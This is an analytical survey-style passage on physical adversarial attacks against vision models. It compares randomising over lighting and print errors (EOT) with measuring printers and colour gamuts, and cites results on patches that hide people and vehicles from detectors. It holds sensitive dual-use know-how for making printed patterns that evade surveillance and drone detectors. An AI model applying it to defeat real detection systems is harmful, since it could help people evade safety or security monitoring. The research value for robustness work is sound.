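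A large light source has a weaker but more widespread effect. Under an overcast sky, light arrives from all directions, so every part of the surface reflects some of it toward the camera. *OpenPBR* (Portsmouth, Kutz and Hill, 2025), the companion to a shared material standard for film and design software, describes a simple approximation in which the renderer adds a reflective layer's reflection and reduces the light from the material underneath by the same share. With a 4% layer, the black patch goes from 0.05 to about 0.09 and the white one from 0.8 to 0.81. The reflected sky therefore cuts the brightness ratio between them by nearly half from every viewpoint, even without a visible highlight.

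### Why a uniform brightness change is not enough

To make their 3D prints robust, Athalye and colleagues multiplied the brightness of each rendering by a random factor between 0.5 and 2.0 and added or subtracted up to 0.15. They also multiplied each colour channel by 0.7 to 1.3 and shifted it by up to 0.15. Later work has kept much the same approach. Brightness is the only lighting effect that *AdvScene* (2026) lists among the transformations that EOT commonly samples.

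These changes apply to the whole image at once. If $x$ is the brightness of a rendered pixel, the simulated photograph has

$$y = g\,x + o$$

with the same $g$ and $o$ for every pixel in a colour channel. Two pixels that start out equal therefore stay equal, apart from noise. Now take two black patches on the boat, both with brightness 0.05, and put a highlight on one of them. In the photograph, one has brightness 1.05 and the other 0.05. No choice of $g$ and $o$ can produce both values from the same input, and neither can any other curve that the simulation applies to the whole image.

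A shadow causes the same problem. Suppose a lamp provides 80% of the light on the deck and the rest of the room provides 20%. Where the cabin blocks the lamp, a white patch drops from 0.8 to 0.16, while an identical patch beside it stays at 0.8. The lit patch needs a factor of 1 and the shadowed one needs 0.2, so no single factor fits both. Drawing thousands of random factors doesn't help, because each one brightens or darkens the whole image uniformly and can't produce a shadow edge, where the brightness changes fivefold along a line unrelated to the pattern.

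Shadow edges can affect a model strongly. *Shadows can be Dangerous* (2022) attacked traffic-sign classifiers using only a shadow. The attack succeeded on 98.23% of one test set and 90.47% of another, and in real-world tests it misled a moving camera more than 95% of the time. The researchers optimised the shadows to cause errors, so an ordinary shadow, such as that of a branch, would cause them far less often. A reply, *Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All* (2022), proposed giving the classifier an adaptive threshold map as an extra input. This map records whether each pixel is brighter or darker than its surroundings, which changes little inside a region that a shadow darkens evenly.

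The evidence on uniform brightness changes is mixed. *We Can Always Catch You* (2021) found that printed patches looked about 30 levels darker in photographs than in their files, on a scale of 0 to 255. One patch worked digitally but failed in print. The researchers then subtracted 30 from every channel and blurred the patch during optimisation, and the new patch worked both digitally and in print. They made both changes together, so it is unclear how much the brightness correction contributed. In *Breaking the Illusion* (2024), a simple digital imitation of a printed patch performed about as well as the original file in the same position, which did not match the results with real patches.

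Attacks seem to tolerate changes in overall light intensity. In simulation, the camouflage of Li and colleagues hid a car from a detector in 96% to 98% of images as light intensity varied tenfold, while the detector missed the plain car in less than 2%. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) photographed 30 types of patch at five light intensities, three distances and many angles, and found that printed patches could still fool an undefended detector. Both tests varied the intensity of the light, so they provide little evidence about the effect of a shadow edge that crosses the pattern. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), which tested patches on real people, even the better-performing patches remained sensitive to lighting and to the wearer's pose and position.

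### A failed attempt with duct tape

*Physical Adversarial Attacks vs The Sim-to-Real Gap*, a post by the technology company Two Six Technologies, describes first-hand an attack that failed outside the simulation. A researcher wanted to hide a person from an object detector using duct tape in seven colours. A script placed simulated two-inch squares of tape on a photograph of a person, following the positions of the joints and other body points. An optimisation loop then selected the most useful squares and added more until the detector no longer found the person, which took about 70 squares.

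The detector still found the person when the researcher wore the real tape. The researcher attributed this to two differences from the simulation. The simulated squares always faced the camera, but the real tape bent around the body. The simulation also had no shadows, so real tape out of direct light looked different. The researcher then covered cardboard and face masks with tape, because rigid pieces should be easier to keep facing the camera. The pieces were hard to keep in place, and this attempt also failed, which the researcher again attributed to angles and lighting.

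Tape comes in ready-made colours, so a printer can't have caused these failures. However, the evidence comes from a company blog post with a few test photographs and no success rates. The researcher didn't test light and angle separately, and the simulated tape colours may have been inaccurate. Duct tape is also fairly shiny, and the post doesn't discuss highlights.

### Coloured light and bounced light

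Light has a colour as well as a brightness. To a first approximation, the value of a pixel in colour channel $c$ is:

$$p_c = g_c\,e_c\,a_c$$

Here $a_c$ is the surface's albedo, $e_c$ is the arriving light and $g_c$ is the camera's gain in channel $c$. A warm bulb with relative strengths of 1.0 in red, 0.9 in green and 0.8 in blue reduces every green value on the object by 10% and every blue value by 20%. If the same light reaches the whole object, the random channel multipliers that Athalye and colleagues used can represent this change well.

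The colour of the light often differs between parts of an object. Outdoors, sunlit areas receive warm light while shadows receive mostly blue light from the sky, so colour as well as brightness changes across the edge of a shadow. Nearby surfaces add their own tint. Suppose a boat stands on a large red tablecloth that reflects 60% of red light and 10% of green and blue, under even white light from above. The deck faces upwards and receives white light. A vertical side of the hull receives half its light from the room and half from the cloth. Relative to the deck, it gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 of the red light but only 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 of the green and blue. In a photograph where the deck looked white, a white hull would look pink, and no single set of channel multipliers for the whole boat could reproduce both.

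Some evidence suggests that reflected light affects classifiers. In *Adversarial Catoptric Light* (2022), coloured light reflected onto real street signs caused errors in 83.5% of 103 outdoor samples. The researchers chose the light to fool the model, so the result is closer to a worst case than to the effect of light reflected from an ordinary object such as a tablecloth.

Ordinary light can also cause errors on objects with no adversarial pattern. *Projecting Trouble* (2018) tested a small research classifier on objects lit by a projector. Plain white light reduced its mean score for the airplane class from 1.000 to 0.151. The classifier was very sensitive to how the objects were placed, so the exact figure means little. But the fabrication gap would still be hard to interpret if the control and adversarial objects were photographed in different light.

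### Separating printer error from the colour of the light

A photograph records only the product of light, albedo and camera gain, so a colour error in the print can look like coloured light. Suppose a patch should be mid-grey, with 0.5 in all three channels, but a camera with equal gains records it as 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40. From that photograph alone, we can't tell whether the print is correct and lit by the warm bulb described above, or the light is white and the printer made the patch too yellow.

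A second photograph under a known bluish light, with strengths of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 in red, green and blue, would show whether the print is correct or yellowish. A correct print would have the values 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50 in this photograph, while a yellowish one would have 0.40, 0.41 and 0.40. The attacker has to know the colour of at least one light. Photographs under several unknown lights show how the lighting changed, but a tint shared by all the photographs could still come from the print.

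A reference chart with known colours helps separate the effects of light and camera from printing errors. If a print meant to be grey with an albedo of 0.5 photographs as 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40, and a chart square with that albedo gives the same values beside it, the light and camera explain the whole shift. The chart has to receive the same light as the print, so it should face the same way and lie outside shadows and highlights. Comparing many printed colours also helps, because coloured light multiplies all of them by roughly the same three numbers, whereas a printer can reproduce grey correctly and still get a saturated blue wrong. The three numbers differ somewhat between colours because pigments respond differently to different lights, as Brunton and colleagues calculated for their resins.

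Physical attack studies don't always separate printer error from the effects of lighting and the camera. *DOEPatch* (2023) printed adversarial patches on cotton T-shirts and photographed them with a phone to collect the colours that the printer could produce. The photographed colours also include the effects of the room's light and the phone's processing, so an optimisation that uses them corrects for that room and phone as well as for the printer. This makes little difference to an attacker who randomises over every colour error, but one who wants to correct for the printer and mistakes the room's light for printer error would add a permanent tint to the print to cancel the light of a single room.

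### Exposure, white balance and clipping

Most cameras set their own exposure, the amount of light they collect for an image. A boat on a dark table may therefore come out brighter than the same boat on a white one. If the exposure doubles, bright patches can clip to white, as they do under a strong highlight. Clipping can also change hues. An orange with red, green and blue values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 would double to 1.8, 1.0 and 0.2, and the camera would record 1.0, 1.0 and 0.2, which is yellow. If the exposure halves, the values of dark patches move closer together and sensor noise hides more of the difference between them.

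Exposure affects the whole image equally, so random brightness changes can represent it if the simulation also clips values above 1. Athalye and colleagues varied brightness from half to double, which covers one photographic stop in each direction.

Automatic white balance is meant to remove the colour of the light, which it usually estimates from the image. A simple version assumes that the scene averages to grey. If a blue object with RGB values of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 fills half of an image with a mid-grey background, this version reduces blue by about 31% and raises red and green by about 29%. If the object fills only 5% of the image, the changes are about 4% and 2%. The recorded colours of an adversarial object can therefore shift as the camera approaches, even under constant light. Real cameras use more careful methods, but these can also be wrong when one strong colour dominates the scene.

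The best direct measurement of an exposure effect comes from *Invisible Perturbations* (2020), which used a light that flickered too fast for people to notice. The camera recorded one row of pixels after another, so the flicker became stripes across the image. The attack achieved its target class in 84% of physical images at an exposure of 1/2000 of a second and in 72% at 1/750. A longer exposure averages over more of the flicker, which weakens the stripes. A printed pattern doesn't flicker, so it wouldn't lose strength this way.

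According to *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021), earlier physical attacks assumed that a camera's optics, sensor and image processing preserve the adversarial pattern. The paper presents attacks that target individual types of camera by exploiting small differences in how they process images. A pattern that works in photographs from one phone may therefore lose strength on another, even with the same print in the same light.

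## The case for randomising over the errors

An attacker who prints a patterned boat rarely knows which lamp will light it, which phone will photograph it or how much the print will differ from the file. Athalye and colleagues argue that reproducing the true distribution of photographs would require a perfect model of all the physics, so the attacker should optimise over a rough proxy distribution instead. The proxy can be inaccurate as long as it is wide enough that most real photographs fall inside it, or close enough to it for the attack to carry over.

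An attacker who randomises over the errors needs no access to the printer, no colour measurements and no photographs of the finished object, and the same ranges work for a turtle and a baseball.

### How wide the ranges are

The brightness and colour ranges from the previous section belong to a longer list, which Athalye and colleagues used for the objects they printed:

| What varies | Range |
|---|---|
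| Rotation of the object | any |
| Camera distance | 2.5 to 3.0, in the units of the scene |
| Shift across the image | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Background | a solid colour, with channel values from 0.1 to 1.0 |
| Brightness of the whole image | multiplied by 0.5 to 2.0 and shifted by up to 0.15 either way |
| Each colour channel | multiplied by 0.7 to 1.3 and shifted by up to 0.15 either way |
| Camera noise | Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0 to 0.1 |

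The last three rows stand in for the lighting, the printer and the camera. To see how much they can change, take one texture value $x$ in one channel. The paper gives no order of operations, so assume that the simulation applies the brightness factor $g$ and shift $o$, then the channel factor $c$ and shift $p$, and finally clips the result to between 0 and 1. Leaving out the noise:

$$y = \text{clip}\big(c\,(g\,x + o) + p\big)$$

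For $x$ = 0.5, the brightest result before clipping is 1.3 × (2.0 × 0.5 + 0.15) + 0.15 = 1.645, and the darkest is 0.7 × (0.5 × 0.5 − 0.15) − 0.15 = −0.08. A mid-grey can therefore come out as anything from black to white. Applying the channel step first gives limits of 1.75 and −0.05, which still cover that full range. Most draws are milder, with about two-thirds falling between 0.35 and 0.9.

A classifier depends more on differences between neighbouring patches than on single values. Within one channel the shifts cancel, so the difference between two texture values is multiplied by $g \times c$, which lies between 0.35 and 2.6 unless values are clipped. The resin printer described earlier, which turns black into 0.07 and white into 0.72, multiplies each value by 0.65 and adds 0.07. Both numbers are well inside the ranges, as is the tint of a warm bulb, so the attacker doesn't have to know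 which of these errors will occur.

### The turtle and the baseball

Athalye and colleagues optimised a turtle and a baseball so that Inception-v3, a standard image classifier, would classify the turtle as a rifle and the baseball as an espresso. They picked both target classes at random. They had the objects made by commercial full-colour 3D printing and took 100 photographs of each while walking around the objects and moving them.

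| Object | Target class | Another wrong class | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier never misread the unpatterned prints, so the control rate is zero for both objects. In many photographs that count as failures of the targeted attack, the pattern still moved the classifier's answer close to the target. When the classifier did not call the turtle a "rifle", its most common answer was "revolver", followed by "holster" and "assault rifle", and it often called the baseball "coffee" or "bakery".

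If the photographs were independent samples, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 73% to 88% for the turtle and from 49% to 68% for the baseball. The photographs are not fully independent, because the researchers photographed each object repeatedly from nearby positions. The bigger limitation is that they tested only two objects, each with one target class.

Athalye and colleagues also simulated 3D objects and report a mean of 83.4% in the target class, with a standard deviation of 21.7 points. They tested 200 textures, made from ten models with 20 random target classes each, and rendered each texture 100 times at random. In photographs, the printed turtle scored 1.4 points below this mean and the baseball 24.4 points below, but these differences don't show how much either object lost in fabrication. Both objects were among the ten models, but the simulation left out the brightness,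 colour and noise changes in the table above, and the paper gives no simulated rate for the two textures that were printed. The baseball's 59% would also not have been unusual in simulation, since it is only about 1.1 standard deviations below the mean.

The simulated and printed results match poorly when every error is counted, not only the intended one. In simulation, the classifier failed to recognise the patterned objects 98.9% of the time and the unpatterned ones 31.2% of the time, a net effect of 67.7 points. For the printed turtle and baseball, the net effects are 98 and 90 points. The effect is 22 to 30 points larger for the prints, but this is more likely because the unpatterned turtle and baseball were easier to recognise than the average of the ten models than because printing strengthened the attack.

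The test does show that a rough substitute was good enough for two objects whose printed colours were visibly wrong. The classifier also labelled the turtle a "rifle" in three photographs taken in very different light. But the researchers report no print of a texture optimised without the colour and brightness changes, so the test can't separate the benefit of randomising colour from that of randomising the viewpoint.

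### Why not a colour map?

Attackers had already tried correcting for the printer. In 2016, Sharif and colleagues attacked a face recognition system with printed eyeglass frames, using a colour map that matched colours in the file to the colours that came out in print. Athalye and colleagues preferred randomisation because the colour accuracy of their 3D prints varied from one print to the next.

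Suppose a test print turns a file value of 0.50 into 0.40. An attacker who relies on that measurement raises the file value to about 0.60 to compensate. If the next print is accurate, the correction makes the patch come out at 0.60 instead of 0.50. Multiplying the channel by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3 covers both prints, which correspond to factors of 0.8 and 1.0.

The strength of this argument depends on how much of the error changes between prints. If every print came out 0.10 too dark, give or take 0.01, a map would remove nearly all of the error and randomisation would be mostly unnecessary. Athalye and colleagues say that accuracy varied but don't measure the variation. They compared a 3D print with its digital texture and a laser printout of the same texture, and found a significant colour error. But this is the total error on one object, and most of it could be the same in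 every print.

They predict that a more faithful printing process, or a finer model that included the printer's gamut, would have let them fool the classifier with smaller changes to the texture. So they defend randomisation as a method that works without good measurements, and accept that it probably makes the pattern more visible than it needs to be.

### What wide ranges cost

Athalye and colleagues say that, in general, a larger distribution of transformations requires a larger change to the texture. For example, making an image robust to rotations of up to 30 degrees takes a smaller change than making it robust to rotation, shifting and rescaling together. In the extreme case, where a transformation replaces every pixel with a random value between 0 and 1, the attack is impossible because the image contains nothing of the texture.

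Suppose, as a simplification, that a pattern's effect on the classifier is proportional to its contrast, and that a certain contrast is just enough when nothing changes the image. If the brightness factor is 0.5 and the channel factor is 0.7, only 35% of the contrast is left, so the pattern needs about 2.9 times as much to begin with. If the attacker measures the printer and narrows the channel factor to between 0.9 and 1.1, the worst combination leaves 45%, and the pattern needs about 2.2 times the contrast. Most of the extra contrast is still needed because the brightness is uncertain, and measuring the printer doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

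Clipping can also erase faint patterns. At the brightest extreme of the ranges, every texture value above about 0.25 turns white, and at the darkest extreme every value below about 0.73 turns black. A pattern that alternates between 0.4 and 0.6 therefore disappears at both extremes, while one that alternates between 0 and 1 survives as 0.35 and 1 in the bright image and 0 and 0.1 in the dark one. Wide ranges therefore favour colours near the ends of the scale, which are the most visible but the hardest to print.

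Randomising over the errors requires a stronger pattern, partly to cover errors that never happen. For their 3D objects, Athalye and colleagues drew each parameter independently, so a strong magenta tint is as likely as the orange tint of an ordinary bulb. Lamps and printers produce some combinations much more often than others. A narrower distribution that favoured the common combinations would cover nearly as many real photographs with a weaker pattern, but building it requires the measurements that randomisation is meant to avoid.

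Randomising has a different drawback for an attacker who doesn't mind a conspicuous pattern. In *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020) optimised opaque patches for 100 target classes over narrow or wide ranges of rotation, then tested them at every angle on 512 images per class. Patches optimised over wider ranges had a higher average success rate but a lower peak. The researchers suggest that parts of a patch compete when they have to work at many angles, so the optimiser produces parts that are fairly good at all of them.

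The same experiments also support randomisation. Patches did badly when the test conditions lay outside the range used to optimise them, so a range that is too narrow can weaken a patch more than one that is too wide. Placing the patch at random in the image was almost as effective as placing it where the classifier was most sensitive. Patches optimised at large sizes also kept more of their effect at small sizes than patches optimised at small sizes kept at large ones. How much a wide range weakens a patch depends heavily on what varies. These tests were digital and changed only the geometry, so they don't show how much strength a patch loses when it is optimised over a wide range of colours.

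### Effects outside the ranges

The brightness and channel changes are uniform, so they leave out highlights and shadow edges. The table also includes no blur from the resin or the camera. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no guarantee for photographs outside the chosen distribution.

They reply that the attacker chooses the distribution. EOT can average over any effect that the simulation can compute and differentiate. They suggest that an expert who needs a stronger guarantee could model the photographs more precisely. An attacker could add random blur, soft shadows or bright spots to the rendered image without simulating the physics behind them.

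Randomising over more effects doesn't reliably help, though. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) optimised patches to hide cars from a detector that looks down from above. They optimised one set with random changes in size, rotation, brightness and contrast, and another with the same changes plus simulated weather, drawn at random from seven options that included fog, snow and rain with blur. On the car's roof, the patch optimised without weather cut objectness, the detector's confidence that a box contains an object, by 72.6%, while the one optimised with weather cut it by only 53.8%.

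Woo and Lee conclude that the weather didn't improve the patches, but their results for mean average precision suggest that it did. The roof patch scored 5.98% without weather and 4.10% with it, and a lower score means a stronger attack. They tested three placements, each on ordinary test images and on images with simulated weather. In all six comparisons, the weather made the attack look weaker by objectness and stronger by precision. Woo and Lee rely on objectness because the optimiser was minimising it. An attacker who cares whether the detector draws correct boxes around cars would conclude that the weather helped.

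### Averages and worst cases

EOT's average can hide failures. Suppose 5% of the simulated photographs show the boat in difficult light. Pattern A gives the target class a probability of 0.95 in the easy photographs and 0.01 in the difficult ones, while pattern B gives it 0.70 in all of them. The average log probability is −0.28 for A and −0.36 for B, so A scores higher under EOT, even though B would fool the classifier in every photograph.

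The logarithm offers some protection because it heavily penalises probabilities near zero. If the difficult light made up more than about 7% of the photographs, EOT would choose B. But the attacker sets that percentage when choosing the ranges, often without noticing, and a light that is rare in the simulation may be the only one in the room where the boat ends up. Attacks on detectors that minimise the average confidence, such as the one by Lou and colleagues, have less protection because a complete failure can add at most 1 to the total.

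The alternative is to optimise for the worst condition. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, put both aims into one formula:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\max_{w}\;\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\,F_i(\delta)\;-\;\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big(w_i-\frac{1}{K}\Big)^2$$

Here $\delta$ is the pattern, and $F_i$ is the attacker's loss under the $i$-th of $K$ types of change, such as a crop or a change in brightness. The weights $w_i$ are non-negative and sum to 1. The inner maximisation puts more weight on whichever change currently gives the attacker the highest loss, and the second term pulls the weights back towards equal values. If $\gamma$ is very large, the weights stay equal and the formula becomes EOT. If $\gamma$ is close to zero, all the weight goes to the change with the highest loss.

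The test used small photographs, each in six versions: the original, two flips, a brightness change, a gamma change (which alters midtones most) and a crop. Across four classifiers, the share of images that fooled the classifier in all six versions rose by 4 to 7 percentage points compared with equal weights, for example from 56.5% to 63.6%. The attack became slightly weaker on some easy versions but gained more on the hard ones, so the average also rose slightly. Both methods had the same limit on how far they could change a pixel, so the gain did not come from more visible changes. However, the test was entirely digital.

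Miao, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, compared the two aims on printed objects. Their attack changes an object's shape to fool models that classify 3D scans, so printed colour plays no part. Their method searches for a varied set of the most harmful rotations and optimises against those, whereas EOT samples rotations at random. Against PointNet, a widely used model for 3D scans, it succeeded 82.5% of the time in simulation, compared with 76.2% for EOT, with equally large changes to the shape. When they printed and scanned 50 objects from each method, the success rates were 80.1% and 72.4%. The advantage survived printing, but it amounts to only about four objects.

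Worst-case optimisation can also give too much weight to unlikely errors. By the formula above, the pattern that alternates between 0.4 and 0.6 disappears completely in only about one random draw in fifty from the ranges used by Athalye and colleagues. Those draws have little effect on EOT, but a pure worst-case search would concentrate on them and push the texture towards black and white, even if no real photograph were ever that overexposed or dark. Worst-case optimisation is only useful if the attacker chooses realistic limits, which takes some of the knowledge that randomisation was supposed to replace.

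A compromise is to keep the average but sample hard conditions more often, as Lou and colleagues do for views and lighting. This corrects for failures that are rare in the simulation, but not for those caused by effects the renderer never draws.

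## The case for measuring the printer and the material

Many of a printer's errors repeat, but randomisation treats every error as unpredictable. If a printer turns a saturated blue into the same duller blue every time, an attacker can print a sample, measure the duller blue and use that colour when optimising the boat's texture. On this view, the attacker should include the repeating errors in the optimisation and randomise only over the rest.

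How much a measurement helps depends on how much of the error repeats. Suppose a printer shifts one colour by $b + v$, where $b$ is the same in every print and $v$ varies from print to print with standard deviation $\sigma$. An attacker who measures $n$ test prints and subtracts their average shift changes the typical (root-mean-square) error of the next print as follows:

$$\sqrt{b^2+\sigma^2}\;\;\longrightarrow\;\;\sigma\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{n}}$$

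With $b$ = 0.10 and $\sigma$ = 0.01, correcting from a single test print cuts the error from 0.10 to 0.014. With $b$ and $\sigma$ both 0.10, it leaves the error at 0.14, and using ten only reduces it to 0.105. If $b$ is smaller than $\sigma$, correcting from a single test print makes the next print worse. Athalye and colleagues didn't separate the two parts of the error, so their results don't show which case applies to their 3D prints.

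### Lists of printable colours

A simple way to use a measurement is to penalise colours that the printer can't make. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime*, did this for their printed eyeglass frames with a non-printability score. For a pixel with colour $\hat p$ and a list $P$ of printable colours, the score is the product of the pixel's distances to every colour on the list:

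$$\text{NPS}(\hat p)=\prod_{p\in P}\lvert \hat p-p\rvert$$

The optimiser adds up the scores of all pixels and tries to keep the total low while also optimising the attack. A pixel whose colour is on the list scores zero, because one of its distances is zero.

The product of a pixel's distances to the printable colours is a poor measure of how far the pixel is from being printable. If a printer can make only the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 in a single channel, a pixel at 0.5 is 0.1 away from the nearest printable value and scores 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.003. A pixel at 0.15 is only 0.05 away but scores 0.05 × 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.0056, nearly twice as much. The score also shrinks as the list of printable colours grows. If a pixel is 0.5 away from each of 30 colours, the product is about one billionth, so the penalty has almost no effect unless the attacker rescales it. *DOEPatch*, the attack that used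 printed T-shirts, avoids both problems by adding up each pixel's distance to its nearest printable colour.

A more serious weakness is that the list often doesn't come from the attacker's own printer. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), Sharif and colleagues did measure their own printer. They photographed a printed palette covering a fifth of the RGB colour space and treated the colours the camera recorded as printable. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, instead say the original score was computed against a fixed reference palette. They object that later studies usually report it for a generic set of colours. The two accounts would be consistent if later attackers reused a published list, which may include colours their own printer can't make and leave out colours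 it can.

*DOEPatch* makes its own list of colours by printing a palette like the one the review describes, photographing it with a phone and reducing the result to 30 colours. The paper then compares the hues in each patch's file with those in a photograph of the patch printed at 30 × 30 cm on a white cotton shirt. The three patches scored between 0.82 and 0.83 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and −1 a complete mismatch.

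The researchers conclude that the score greatly reduced colour loss, but they don't report printing a patch optimised without it. The comparison also covers only hue. A red of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2 that prints as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3 keeps its hue but is much duller. They compared histograms, which count how often each hue occurs, so the result doesn't depend on whether the hues are in the right places.

### Fitted colour maps

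A colour map predicts what an unprintable colour will turn into, which a list of printable colours can't do. To build one, the attacker prints a chart, records what each file colour became, and fits a function from one to the other. The optimiser then applies this function to the texture at every step, so the model it attacks receives the colours as they would print.

*Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019) describes an early version of this measurement. The researchers printed a colour chart on a shirt, photographed it with an iPhone X and collected 960 pairs of colours. They fitted a quadratic polynomial that predicts each printed channel from the three file channels, their squares and their products. The products are included because inks mix, so the amount of blue in the file can change how much red the print reflects. A full quadratic has ten terms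 for each channel, or 30 weights in total, so 960 pairs are plenty to fit it.

A quadratic fits poorly at the edge of the gamut. If a printer reproduces blue accurately up to 0.7 and prints higher values as 0.7, the true curve rises in a straight line and then goes flat. A quadratic bends gradually, so it will be wrong near the corner.

A small neural network can fit a sharper corner in the colour mapping. *TRAP* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses one in an attack on robot-control models, in which a printed pattern on the table makes the robot pick up the wrong object. The team printed a board of reference colours, photographed it, and trained a 387-parameter network with two hidden layers of 16 units to convert the file colours into the photographed ones. During optimisation, the network recolours the pattern before the software warps it into the perspective of the table.

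Huang and colleagues show a real photograph beside simulated images with and without the correction, and the corrected image looks closer to the photograph. They say that a pattern optimised without such a correction generally fails once printed, but they give no success rates with and without the colour network, so their results don't show how much of the attack's strength the network preserved.

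One threat model lets the attacker calibrate colours where the attack will happen. A photograph of a colour board captures the effects of the light and the camera as well as those of the printer and the material. This helps when the object stays on one table with fixed cameras, but not when it is something like a boat that someone carries from room to room.

Any colour map also has a flat region where file values fall outside the printer's range. If file values of 0.8 and 1.0 both print as 0.7, the gradient there is zero or close to it. The map still prevents the attacker from relying on an unprintable blue, but its gradient doesn't help the optimiser find a better colour for that pixel.

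### Optimising within a measured gamut

An attacker can avoid these flat regions by allowing only colours that the printer has produced. Shrestha and colleagues did this for a flat decal, 2 m wide, meant to hide a vehicle from a drone when stuck on top of it. They generated images of ten vehicle models in a simulator, optimised the decals on seven of the models and tested them on 2,534 views of the other three, from altitudes of 19 to 63 m.

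To measure the gamut, they printed a chart of 216 colours on the printer and material they planned to use, then scanned it. The scanner provides its own light, so the measurement doesn't depend on room lighting. The median CIEDE2000 difference between the requested and printed colours was 14.4, and 5% of the colours were off by more than about 25. The average chroma fell from 60.1 to 32.7, making the printed colours about 46% less vivid. They reduced the chart to eight printable colours for the optimisation.

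The software replaces each colour in the decal with the closest of these. This rounding has no useful gradient, so Shrestha and colleagues added a penalty that steers the optimiser towards the printable colours $c_k$:

$$L_{\text{ink}}=\frac{1}{\Delta_{\text{ref}}}\;\mathbb{E}_u\!\left[-\beta\log\sum_k e^{-\Delta E_{00}(\delta(u),\,c_k)/\beta}\right]$$

Here $\delta(u)$ is the decal's colour at position $u$, $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed tolerance that sets the scale, and $\beta$ is 0.25. The expression in brackets is a soft minimum, which is close to the distance to the nearest printable colour but also accounts for other nearby colours. If a pixel is 2.0 units from one printable colour and 2.1 from another, the first gets about 60% of the weight and the second 40%. If the distances are 2.0 and 3.0, the split is about 98% to 2%. An ordinary minimum would ignore the second colour in both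 cases. Measuring distance with CIEDE2000 gives more weight to differences that people notice, whereas the non-printability score uses plain RGB distance.

They applied the same reasoning to the detail that a drone camera can record. If the decal has $R$ texels (texture pixels) across a side of $s$ metres, and each pixel of the photograph covers $g$ metres of ground, the number of texels in one photograph pixel is:

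$$\rho=\frac{R\,g}{s}=\frac{256\times 0.056}{2.0}=7.17$$

Each pixel averages a block of about 7 × 7 texels, and the whole decal spans only 36 pixels. The finest stripes the image can record are two pixels, or 11 cm, apart. The software blurs the decal by an amount based on $\rho$ before placing it in the image, so the optimised pattern can't depend on detail that the camera would lose.

At an altitude of about 40 m, each pixel of the simulated camera covers 0.056 m. $\rho$ is 3.6 at 20 m and 10.8 at 60 m. The measured attack rates depend on distance in a similar way. Against SegFormer-B0, one of the two models the decal was optimised against, it succeeded in 69% of near-vertical views from 19 to 30 m and in 3.6% of those from 50 to 63 m.

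Shrestha and colleagues still randomised over errors they hadn't measured, drawing a new combination of surface reflectance, ink response, shine and light at every step. Their method combines measurement with EOT, using the chart to set the available colours and random draws to cover how those colours change afterwards.

### Does a measured gamut weaken the attack?

Shrestha and colleagues tested whether limiting the optimiser to eight duller colours weakens the decal. They optimised two decals with the same 17 recorded settings and changed only the colours. One used the measured colours, and the other used a generic set spread evenly over the RGB cube, which comparable software often assumes. They repeated each optimisation with three random seeds and tested the decals against eleven models. CLIPSeg, one of the models, takes a text description of what to look for. They gave it three descriptions,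 which makes thirteen test conditions. The table has only twelve rows because CLIPSeg didn't find any vehicles with the description "a vehicle seen from above", even without a decal.

Segmentation models label every pixel of an image. The rates are the share of vehicles that the model detected without a decal but missed with one, averaged over the three seeds. The control is an unoptimised cargo marking of the same size.

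| Model | Control | Generic colours | Measured colours | Difference | Seed ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Segmentation, fixed classes** | | | | | |
| DeepLabv3-R101 | 0.173 | 0.655 | 0.775 | +0.120 | separate |
| SegFormer-B0 | 0.001 | 0.106 | 0.147 | +0.041 | separate |
| SegFormer-B2 | 0.000 | 0.012 | 0.017 | +0.005 | separate |
| FCN-R50 | 0.012 | 0.187 | 0.213 | +0.025 | overlap |
| UPerNet-ConvNeXt-T | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.060 | +0.010 | overlap |
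| UPerNet-Swin-T | 0.003 | 0.037 | 0.035 | −0.003 | overlap |
| **Segmentation from text** | | | | | |
| CLIPSeg, "a car" | 0.326 | 0.553 | 0.434 | −0.120 | separate |
| CLIPSeg, "a parked car" | 0.370 | 0.536 | 0.414 | −0.122 | separate |
| **Detection** | | | | | |
| YOLOv8n | 0.037 | 0.062 | 0.044 | −0.018 | separate |
| FCOS | 0.049 | 0.066 | 0.056 | −0.010 | separate |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.011 | 0.034 | 0.027 | −0.007 | barely separate |
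| RetinaNet | 0.034 | 0.054 | 0.051 | −0.002 | overlap |

The measured colours produced a stronger decal against three of the six segmentation models with fixed classes, down from all six before the experiment was repeated. The generic colours were clearly better against CLIPSeg and two of the four detectors. With only three seeds per decal, an exact test can't give a p-value below 0.10, even when the ranges don't overlap.

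The gain against SegFormer-B2 is only half a percentage point. The gain is largest against DeepLabv3-R101, but that model found only 678 of the 2,534 vehicles when they had no decal. Neither decal has much effect on the detectors, and in the first run the unoptimised marking accounted for roughly a third to nine-tenths of their raw rates, depending on the detector and the decal.

The choice of control affects how strong the decals look. On SegFormer-B0, the cargo marking caused failures in 0.1% of cases, while a plain grey square of the same size caused failures in 8.2%. The decal with measured colours caused failures in 12.7% of cases in the first run, so its net effect is 12.6 percentage points against the marking and 4.5 against the square. This doesn't change the comparison between the two sets of colours, since both have the same control.

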